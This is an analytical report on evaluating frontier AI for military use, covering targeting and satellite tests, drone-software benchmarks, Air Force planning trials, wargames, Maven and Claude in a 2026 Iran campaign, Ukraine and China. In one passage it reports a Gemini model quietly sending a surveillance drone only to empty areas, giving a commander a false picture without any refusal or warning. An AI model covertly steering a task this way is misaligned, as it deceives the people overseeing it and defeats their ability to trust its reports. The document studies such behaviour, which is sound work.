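Each model had 32 attempts at the satellite task. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 51 to 82 percent. A model that never marked it in 32 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 11 percent. These intervals estimate how often each model would mark the school if Vals repeated the test on Minab. They provide very little information about other schools, because every attempt used the same site. To estimate a general error rate, an evaluator would need images of hundreds of schools, clinics and barracks, with only a few attempts at each.

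A model may score zero because it recognised the school or because it was reluctant to mark anything. Refusals were unreliable in these tests. The OpenAI models that never marked the school under standard requests did mark it in other trials, which suggests that caution explains their zero scores better than recognition does.

Results from Anthropic's models show how a test of willingness can mislead when read as a measure of capability. According to Albeu, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in only 6 percent of the satellite trials, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. An analyst who read these figures as a measure of skill would report a fifteenfold improvement in less than a year, but the older model could presumably identify the military buildings too. In January 2026, Anthropic revised Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave,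 and made it more supportive of national security work. Vals attributes the rise to this revision, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the timing is only suggestive.

In the second test, Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, could choose where the drone went next. It worked out what followed its reports and began sending the drone only to places with nobody in them. Although many people would approve of that, it would give a commander a different reason to worry. A headquarters relying on the survey would have received truthful reports that gave a false picture of the area, and no refusal would have alerted anyone to the problem.

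The tests bear on intelligence analysis and target identification. Vals AI says they did not measure how accurately the models find targets, whether their choices would be lawful in war, or how well they would work within the US military's own procedures. NDTV adds that the researchers had no access to the versions that AI companies tailor for government. The published results also lack a human baseline showing how often trained analysts mark the school when they get the same images and instructions and no other intelligence. The models would look dangerous if analysts marked it 5 percent of the time, but at 50 percent the problem would lie more with the task.

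Large language models are also still too slow to steer an attack drone in its last seconds of flight. Jaff and Ozerov are more concerned about an indirect route, in which a general model labels large amounts of video and an engineer uses the labels to train a small, fast system. If the general model confused soldiers with medics, the small system would do the same, and its users might never learn where the error came from.

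Whether a model complies with a request matters most when a government is assessing what a small group could get from a commercial product. It matters much less for a rival state, which can train its own models or alter ones whose files are public. The results can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI both told reporters that they were developing further safeguards, and one update could change every number in the table without changing how well any model reads images.

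*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports on a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Federal investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the products' safeguards. Calling the plans "viable" is a claim about the models' competence as well as their willingness to answer. The plans are evidence of uplift only if the same investigators would have written worse ones with a search engine and a library. The finding carries over poorly to operational planning by an army, because a military plan has to coordinate many units against an enemy who fights back, while a terrorist attack may need only a few people and an undefended target. It is more relevant to non-state groups that lack expertise of their own.

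### Finding people and writing drone software

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports direct tests of competence in intelligence analysis and weapons engineering, two of the six areas that matter to an evaluator. Anthropic tested its own models alongside Chinese ones and uses the results to argue for limits on China's access to advanced chips. This is a reason to want independent replication, although the report also records many failures by Anthropic's models.

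One intelligence task was to work out which accounts on different social networks belonged to the same person. Anthropic generated 200 of these puzzles, set in two fictional protest movements. A typical puzzle contained about 37,000 words, which an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, the best performer, delivered a complete assessment in about 11 minutes, nearly 14 times as fast as the reading alone. The comparison uses an estimated reading speed rather than a real analyst's time, and it does not measure whose answer would be better. The posts were also artificial, with repetitive phrasing that real people would not use.

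The second task was to say where a photograph was taken, using only the image. Across 6,000 photographs, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, compared with 181 km for Opus 5 and 385 km for the open Chinese model Kimi K3. For a human comparison, Anthropic took figures from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess locations from street-level images. The top 0.01 percent of players have a median error of 151 km, and good amateurs 1,714 km.

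Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at this task. Its comparison with human players is loose, because the players saw different images and could look around the scene, which should have helped them. Unaided people are also the wrong baseline for measuring uplift. The human figures come from a 2024 paper by Haas and colleagues, which is mainly about PIGEON, a narrow AI system that beat leading players. An intelligence agency deciding whether to buy a frontier model should compare it with a tool like PIGEON.

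An error of 37 km is too large for aiming at anything. Mythos Preview placed about 24 percent of the photographs within a kilometre, which an analyst could use to choose which town to search, but not which house. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests are more like finding people in large urban areas for monitoring than locating a position on a thinly populated battlefield in near-real time.

A third task was to locate the homes of 1,697 social media users from a week of each user's posts from 2010. The median error was 20 km for the best model and 31 km for the weakest, so the models' performance differed much less than on photographs. Between them, the models reliably located 8 percent of users' homes to within a kilometre. Most of those users had mentioned a street, a venue or a college building. A disciplined army forbids its soldiers to post such details, so the result applies more to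 careless targets than to a competent enemy.

#### Simulated drones

The weapons engineering test required models to write flight software for a simulated quadcopter and improve it over a fixed number of test flights. In the hardest of the three tasks, the drone had to reach a vehicle that an operator had already selected. Opus 5's software succeeded on 80 percent of flights when the vehicle was parked and brightly coloured, and on 47 percent when it was moving at a steady speed. When the vehicle was drab, its success rate was 8 percent, and every other model scored zero. No model's software consistently handled camouflage, evasive driving or decoys.

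Across all nine settings, Opus 5 succeeded on 20 percent of 540 flights and Kimi K3 on 1.6 percent. These averages depend on how many easy and hard settings the designers included, so they are useful for ranking models but nearly meaningless as forecasts. The differences between settings are more informative. Performance was good when the target did nothing to protect itself and fell sharply when it took the measures expected of an enemy.

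Performance fell in the same way on the other two tasks. The better models nearly always landed a weight released from a drone within five metres of a stationary mark, but wind gusts and a weaving target cut the best success rate to 28 percent. On a navigation task, every model except Sonnet 5 flew the route when satellite positioning worked. When the signal disappeared near the end, Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres away, and a slowly drifting false signal misled every model.

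AI-assisted engineers could achieve more than these scores suggest. The models worked alone, without the internet or existing software to build on. Some real drones also carry a dedicated device for keeping track of a target, which would remove the most common failure. The scoring also counted every early attempt. An engineer who crashed a simulated drone eleven times before getting the code to work might have spent only an afternoon, but would score 1 out of 12 on Anthropic's measure. A government that wants to assess the finished product should test the final version on new flights, as Anthropic did in the navigation task.

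The simulation also overstates the models' ability because its camera and scenery were far simpler than real ones. No human engineers attempted the tasks for comparison. Anthropic states that it did not measure uplift directly, so the tests cannot show how much sooner a team would finish with a model's help, or whether a group without engineers could finish at all. Even with a model's help, materials and manufacturing would limit such a group.

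The models ranked differently on different tasks. The Mythos models were far ahead of Opus 5 on photographs, apparently because of their greater knowledge of the world, while Opus 5 led on most of the drone tasks. Kimi K3 nearly matched the best models on easier account-linking puzzles but fell far behind on guiding a drone to a vehicle. A government that tracked a rival's progress with one overall score would badly misjudge at least one of these areas.

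### Officers and planning software

The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) are relevant to operational planning and compared software with people. Three took place in 2025, the last of which was the Nellis planning trial that produced the 97 and 48 percent figures. In each, programmers had a short period to build tools, which officers then used in simulated combat.

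In the first experiment, AI software sped up staff decisions sevenfold, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Coders from industry and the Air Force's unit at Nellis had spent two weeks building the software.

In the second experiment, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds. According to Breaking Defense (2025), a general told reporters that the software generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of the plans would work. The sevenfold and 400-fold figures come from different experiments and cannot be compared exactly. The 400-fold figure is larger, as one would expect, because it describes a machine producing options for people to read, while the sevenfold figure describes people reaching decisions.

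Past a certain point, more options are a burden unless the software can also rank them reliably. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force, or about 300 per problem. If an officer spent one minute checking each (an invented figure), a single problem would take five hours. In one case described in the same account, 70 percent of recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of the 300 options would be faulty, and the officer would not know which. The Air Force adds that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised validity above 90 percent, which would still leave up to 30 faulty options.

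The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the general's measured account with the Air Force's press release, in which one colonel said the experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". The two accounts are compatible, but a buyer would learn only from the general's that someone has to check the plans.

In the third experiment, seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, supplied tools to American, British and Canadian operators. Henley quotes an officer saying that the tools were "up to 90%" faster. That is slightly lower than the saving from cutting 19 minutes to one, which is about 95 percent.

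The 97 percent figure is for the best solutions, and choosing the best of several tools inflates the score. Suppose each of the seven tools had a true success rate of 85 percent and graders checked 30 plans from each. By chance, the highest of the seven scores would average about 94 percent. The Air Force could easily correct for this by testing the winning tool on new problems. Chance could not explain most of the gap between 97 and 48 percent, though, so the software probably did produce workable plans more often than the officers on these problems.

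It is harder to say what that result implies about frontier AI, because Henley does not identify the kind of AI in each tool. The plans had to account for fuel, timing, routes and the mix of aircraft, which conventional optimisation software has done for decades. Language models may have only read the orders or explained the software's results, or they may have done much more. Outsiders cannot attribute the test result to frontier models unless the Air Force publishes the tools' designs.

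The headline figures also do not measure uplift, because they compare machines with people. The test conditions favoured the tools as well. Organisers introduced bad weather by hand because the simulation could not fully represent it, and the official account does not mention jamming, tired staff or an enemy trying to feed the software false reports.

#### Errors that look plausible

The Air Force team said it observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, in the third experiment. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. The strength of this finding depends on how many plans the organisers checked and how carefully. If they had closely examined 100 plans and found no errors, for instance, the true error rate could still have been about 3 percent. Subtle errors are also the ones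 a busy observer is most likely to miss.

HalluLens, a benchmark that Bang and colleagues published in April 2025, found a far higher error rate, but for an older model and a different task. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, gave wrong answers to about 45 percent of the short factual questions it attempted from memory. That rate does not apply to the models of late 2026, or even to GPT-4o in a headquarters that gave it the relevant documents. A planning staff needs an error rate for its own tool, measured on its own documents, including some that are wrong.

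### Wargames

Wargames include an opponent, which most of the planning tests lack. The best-known comparison between language models and human experts is now dated. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave the same scenario to OpenAI models of that period. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive.

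Some of the differences came from how the models represented groups. When the researchers had a model simulate a team's discussion, the members hardly disagreed. Telling the model that they were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. An army that used such a model to rehearse against an enemy staff would be practising against an opponent without factions or personality. Newer models may well do better, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

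Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of a model's competence, because the experts did not fight the war either and no one knows whether their choices would have worked. A model that disagreed with them might have made a worse choice or a better one.

Later studies have looked at how models behave when they play by themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models, including GPT-4o, in 90 simulated conflicts. Its measures included how often each model chose civilian or dual-use targets (sites with both civilian and military functions) and how much harm to civilians it would tolerate. Like Vals's second test, the simulations ran over several turns, so they could show whether a model's restraint changed as a conflict went on. The study compared the models only with each other, so its results can help a buyer choose between them but can't show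 whether any of them is safer than a human planner.

Computer Weekly describes a 2026 study of simulated nuclear crises in which none of three models ever chose to surrender, accommodate the opponent or de-escalate. Nuclear threats rarely made the other model comply and usually led it to escalate. The scenario is nuclear rather than conventional, but it shows a problem with any wargame in which models play both sides. If the models were trained on similar text and all tend not to back down, the escalation may result from pitting them against each other, and a human opponent might have stopped it.

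A wargame could measure how much a frontier model helps a military staff by pitting staffs with and without the model against equally skilled human opponents. The opponents would need several games to learn the model's habits. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly criticizes AI companies for testing their models in controlled, static settings, which reveal little about how the systems behave under time pressure and in a hierarchy. For example, testing a model by itself can't show whether a lieutenant who doubts its recommendation would keep quiet because the colonel had already praised it.

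### Aircraft and boats

Trials of uncrewed systems use real machinery or realistic simulators, but they mostly test narrow AI. The most famous are dogfights. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a simulator contest between AI programs and an experienced F-16 pilot. The winning program beat the pilot in all five fights. However, it had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft has, and the fights used only guns at close range, while modern air combat relies heavily on missiles.

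Five straight wins are also weaker evidence than they sound. Even if the fights were independent, the result would be compatible with a true chance of winning as low as 48 percent. They were not really independent, because the same pilot flew all of them and had little time to work out how to beat an unfamiliar opponent.

In September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force had AI software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range manoeuvres over California against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but, according to DARPA, did not need to take over during the dogfights. The agency did not announce who won. The trial therefore tested whether the software could fly safely near another aircraft at high speed, which it did. It gives analysts no figure for the quality of an AI-flown fighter to use in Lanchester's equations.

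The US Navy's trials of drone boats in 2025 went worse. In August, Reuters reported that one boat had stalled during a test off California, and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters's sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

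Such incidents show how systems can fail but not how often, because news reports do not count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Reliability matters more as the number of boats grows. If each boat had a 98 percent chance of completing a mission without a fault (an invented figure), a group of 20 would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure. One stalled boat can also block the next. The case for using many cheap machines depends on their working together as well as they work separately, and the collision is a small piece of evidence that they may not.

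No frontier model steered the fighter or the boats, but one might help with the programming. DARPA said the X-62A teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. A model that writes and checks code could shorten the time between flights, though the 21 flights would still have to take place, with a safety pilot on board and another aircraft in the sky. The Navy's boats also had to go to sea before anyone learned that one company's software could fail to communicate with another's hull.

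## What recent wars show

Unlike most controlled tests, wars involve a real enemy. But the same war can't be fought both with and without a frontier model for comparison, so when a campaign goes well, the cause could be AI, a larger force, a weak opponent or several of these together.

Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began alongside Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, is the most detailed public case of a frontier model being used in combat. The war in Ukraine provides much more evidence about drones, but most of it concerns narrow AI. China's armed forces have not used language models in a war, so outsiders rely on papers and purchasing records.

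### How Central Command used Maven and Claude

Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, ran much of its targeting through the Maven Smart System. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the usual targeting process in six steps:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, with a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
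3. A specialist matches targets to available munitions.
4. A lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for flying units.

Maven shortens at least some of these steps. It takes in satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and existing intelligence databases. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Narrow AI first scans the images and puts a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check its labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time, order the strike and watch the result in the same software.

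Accounts of Claude's role differ. A source familiar with the military's use of the model told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised large numbers of intelligence reports. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other components work together and makes them easier to use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Washington Post described a larger role, reporting in a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

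These accounts are compatible if older software took the coordinates from databases and sensors while Claude read the reports that helped to rank them. This division of work is an inference, because the Pentagon has not published which component did what. It declined to give specific examples from the war, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the combined system could review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. People still made the decision to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. It is much less clear how closely people examined each target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from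 the British think tank RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear.

### Checking the figures

The two best-known figures come from official statements. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the figure of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. On 8 April, the White House gave the total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Klare. Central Command gave the other totals, which appear in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* and its own *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes the Pentagon court filing that gave the 96-hour figure.

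| Time since the campaign began | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | Over 1,250 | 250 |
| 96 hours | About 2,000 | 375 |
| 10 days | Over 5,000 | 500 |
| 29 days | Over 11,000 | 316 |
| 38 days | Over 13,000 | 222 |

The averages are approximate because most of the totals are rounded minimums, but they still show that the first day was exceptional. US forces struck about a quarter as many targets on the second day, and averaged about 340 a day over the whole campaign. All of these counts come from the US government. They are counts of targets, each of which can take several missiles, though War on the Rocks and others call the 13,000 "strikes".

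The claim of 5,000 targets in a day comes from Manson's book, as reported in War on the Rocks. Nothing in the official totals suggests that US forces came near that number on any day. It is more likely an estimate of how many targets the software can process. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven, and an anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting a further five times faster. Together, those gains would take a staff from 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then to 5,000. At that rate, the staff could have processed the campaign's 13,000 targets in under three days, but US forces took 38 days to hit them.

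### How much of the tempo came from AI

A force can't strike more targets in a day than its slowest stage allows. Suppose a force's staff can prepare 400 targets a day and its aircraft and missiles can hit 1,000 (invented figures). A model that triples the staff's output raises the number struck from 400 to 1,000. If the staff could already prepare 1,200, the same model wouldn't raise the number struck. To know what Claude contributed, an evaluator would have to know which stage limited Central Command's strikes, and that stage probably changed during the campaign.

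Firepower may well explain how US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command called its force the "largest regional concentration of American military firepower in a generation", and it included aircraft carriers, long-range bombers and new one-way attack drones. Staffs had also prepared the opening target list before the war, so the figure measures how fast US forces could strike, not how fast anyone could find targets.

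Weak opposition in the air would also have raised the pace of strikes. US cyber and space attacks supported the first strikes, and the White House counted about 1,500 air-defence targets among the 13,000. Once an enemy has lost most of its radars and missile batteries, aircraft can return more often and carry cheaper, shorter-range bombs. An opponent that could shoot down many aircraft would reduce the number of flights however fast the headquarters worked, so the Iranian figures are a poor guide to a war with China.

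Munitions supply is another limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the war had revealed a need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Producing target lists faster does not supply more missiles, and it may use up the existing ones sooner.

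Older software probably accounts for much of the time that staffs saved. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before these tools, people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If ordinary data integration cut the collecting time by nine-tenths, the whole job would go about eight times as fast without a language model, which is close to the tenfold gain that CSIS reports. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, but they suggest that Maven could have saved a lot of time just by putting everything on one screen.

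There is some evidence that frontier AI made a real contribution. Cooper said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of generative AI in Maven, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign, at one point reaching about 20 billion tokens a day. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, so that peak would average about 250,000 tokens per user, as much as a heavy user who writes code with AI might use in a day. Automated agents may have used many of the tokens. The increase is good evidence that staffs under pressure wanted the model's help, but it can't show whether they struck more targets because of it.

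Officials have also credited the same strikes to different models. In the court filing, Stanley said US forces had deployed over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets in four days. He called this a testament to the efficiency made possible by Grok, a frontier model from Elon Musk's company xAI. But according to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, the filing's sentence with those numbers credits Maven as a whole. CSIS names only Anthropic's models as powering Maven's language features. Grok and Anthropic's models may both have been in use. The government submitted the filing to seek dismissal of a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

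After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, so some staffs may have worked for a time without a frontier model. The Pentagon could use its own records to compare their output before, during and after that gap. This would be a crude test, but it would provide better evidence than anything now public.

#### The comparison with Iraq in 2003

The XVIII Airborne Corps' comparison of 20 targeting staff with 2,000 in 2003 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, according to CSIS. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, nevertheless applied it to the Iran war. Palantir announced its plan to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024, so the result cannot be due to Claude. An exercise also lacks much of what made the work hard in 2003, including a real enemy trying to hide.

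The claims about tempo are hard to reconcile. The tenfold gain implies an old maximum of about 100 targets a day, but War on the Rocks reports a doubling since 2003, which implies that US forces were striking somewhat under 500 a day then, without Maven. The tenfold figure may refer to targets that a staff develops from new intelligence, and the doubling to targets that forces hit. Anyone who quotes only the tenfold figure will greatly overestimate how much the fighting itself sped up.

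### Targets struck and military results

A count of targets measures effort. An empty hut and a missile factory each add one to the count, and it can grow simply because software makes it easy to add targets. US forces had struck about 5,500 targets by 11 March, when President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target", and they later struck about 7,500 more.

Changes in what the enemy can do are a better measure. Caine said on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent since the start of the operation and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. The strikes probably caused much of this decline, but Iran may also have been running short of missiles or saving them, since it had launched more than 500 in the early days. AI's contribution is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how many of the targeted launchers the staff would have found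 without AI.

Hitting 1,000 targets in a day did not prevent a heavy Iranian response. An Army investigation described the attacks on US bases in the war's opening hours as the most intense sustained aerial attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. On 1 March, an undetected drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait.

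The naval campaign shows the same gap between targets and results over a longer period. Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy was high on Central Command's target list, and by 28 March the command counted more than 150 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed. In early December, Iran was still claiming that tankers had hit mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and US forces were still enforcing a blockade, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Hormuz* (2026). Iran's claims may be false or exaggerated. But a country can lay mines from small boats that are cheap to replace, so damaging or destroying 150 vessels may do little to stop it. Defense One cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who saw "operational excellence" in the American campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims.

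### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

Satellite images and officials' accounts largely agree on how the school became a target. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, and by 2018 the site had brightly painted walls and a sports pitch. The school also had a "years-long online presence", according to the legal site Just Security. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military, and Central Command's officers used that data to set the coordinates.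 One analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

The site was entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

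People had also removed or ignored other safeguards. Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, Cohen reported in the CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but by September officials were listing over-reliance on AI among the causes. These statements can both be true, because the label was wrong years before Maven recommended the site, and over-reliance may help explain why nobody corrected it. The military has made this kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999, an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used outdated maps to identify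 the target.

Several important facts are not public:

- whether Claude or any other language model processed information about the school;
- why Maven recommended the site for the first day;
- what the people who approved the strike saw, and how long they spent on it;
- whether a slower staff with older tools would have caught the mistake.

The Pentagon's report might answer some of these questions, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Vals AI's tests with satellite images of Minab cannot substitute for the report, because Central Command's error began with a database label rather than an image.

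Evaluators could study this kind of failure safely by hiding 50 outdated entries among 1,000 practice targets and counting how many a staff catches with Maven and how many it catches with older tools under the same deadline. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the feature says it has caught some anomalies. Evaluators could use the same exercise to count how many outdated entries the feature misses.

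### Ukraine: cheap drones and narrow AI

The war in Ukraine has lasted long enough for both sides to adapt to each other, which makes it better evidence about the military balance than five weeks of strikes on Iran. It mostly shows the effect of cheap drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Both armies also use drones to watch the ground near the front so closely that neither can easily gather vehicles for an attack. Because both sides have them, drones have mainly made attacking harder for everyone.

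Most of these drones depend on a pilot with a video link, which jamming can cut. In May 2023, Watling and Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to all causes, including jamming, and reported that Russia had roughly one major jamming system for every ten kilometres of front. In February 2025, they estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. At those rates, Ukraine had to launch two and a half to five of these drones for each one that reached its target.

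Software that guides the drone for the last part of its flight can solve much of this problem. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $200 (invented prices), a rise from 15 to 75 percent would cut the cost of each hit from about $3,300 to about $930. But onboard autonomy was still rare. Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, when its factories made nearly two million drones. Both armies have also turned to drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which don't need AI and can't be jammed.

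The guidance software is narrow AI that runs on a small chip and does tasks such as keeping a vehicle in the centre of the picture. Frontier models could help considerably with programming in a war where each side keeps changing its radio frequencies and jammers, but the figures for drone losses and hits do not isolate the effect of any such help.

Maven's earlier use in Ukraine is a reason for caution about the numbers from Iran. Ukrainian forces received a basic version in 2022 to help identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings, with mixed results, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in conflicts. Snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven's image recognition, and in desert terrain its accuracy can fall below 30 percent. Newer versions may do better, but targets that move and hide are much harder for the software to identify than buildings whose coordinates have been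 in a database for years.

### What outsiders can see of China's military

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have shown clear interest in language models. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at PLA-linked institutions had adapted an early version of Meta's open Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. In October 2025, it reported that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a system built on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. This comparison does not measure the quality of the assessments.

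The clearest sign of actual use is in support work. The Cipher Brief reports that an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that DeepSeek had become part of the PLA's effort to modernise its healthcare. Better hospital administration could return wounded soldiers to duty sooner, but using AI for healthcare is weak evidence that the PLA can plan a campaign with it. A security specialist told the outlet that China also runs models that are not publicly available, so its capability could be greater or smaller than public comparisons suggest.

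A procurement notice shows only that an office wanted something. The supplier may deliver late or not at all, and officers may not use the software. An office may also name DeepSeek because a fashionable model makes a budget request easier to approve. Even in the United States, software can take 18 months to go from announcement to approval for use on military networks, according to Stanley, so a notice may describe a capability that is still years from routine use. Notices may also understate what the PLA is buying, since it has little reason to advertise its most sensitive purchases.

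An analyst can learn more from these records by following one purchase over time. A notice followed by a contract, a delivery, a training course and an appearance in an exercise is much stronger evidence than the notice alone. A repeat order from the same unit would suggest that it found the first version useful, although armed forces also renew contracts for software that its users dislike.

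## How governments assess frontier AI today

Outsiders have to rely on tenders and contracts to infer how China's army uses AI. A government can learn much more about models made at home, because it can ask developers for early access and watch its own staffs use the models. It can then try to determine whether a model would be dangerous if someone else used it and, separately, whether it works well enough for the government's own use.

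Governments assess both whether a model could help a small group solve hard engineering problems and whether a headquarters could rely on its answers. The same test result can be alarming on the first question and disappointing on the second. Suppose a model solves a hard engineering problem in 30 percent of attempts (an invented figure). A small group that can check each answer with a test flight may keep trying, and five independent attempts would give it an 83 percent chance of at least one success. A headquarters that has to act on the first answer would be wrong 70 percent of the time. In the United States, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies deal mainly with the first question, and the Pentagon with the second.

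### The TRAINS taskforce

TRAINS appears to be the only US body whose published remit names conventional military capabilities. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute has chaired it since its creation in November 2024. According to NIST, its founding members were:

- the Pentagon, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks;
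- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in TRAINS. Together they develop evaluation methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Because the Pentagon is a member, TRAINS could in principle draw on both military staffs and model testers, which few other bodies can do. But its stated purpose includes preventing adversaries from misusing American technology, so it focuses more on the first question.

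The legal footing of the TRAINS taskforce is now unclear. NIST presented it as a way to carry out President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which President Trump replaced in June 2026. The new memorandum neither mentions nor abolishes the taskforce.

### What CAISI has tested

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and checking foreign systems for back doors.

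OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026, CAISI made similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an interagency taskforce at CAISI would let officials from across the government test models, including in classified settings. NIST later removed its press release about the agreements.

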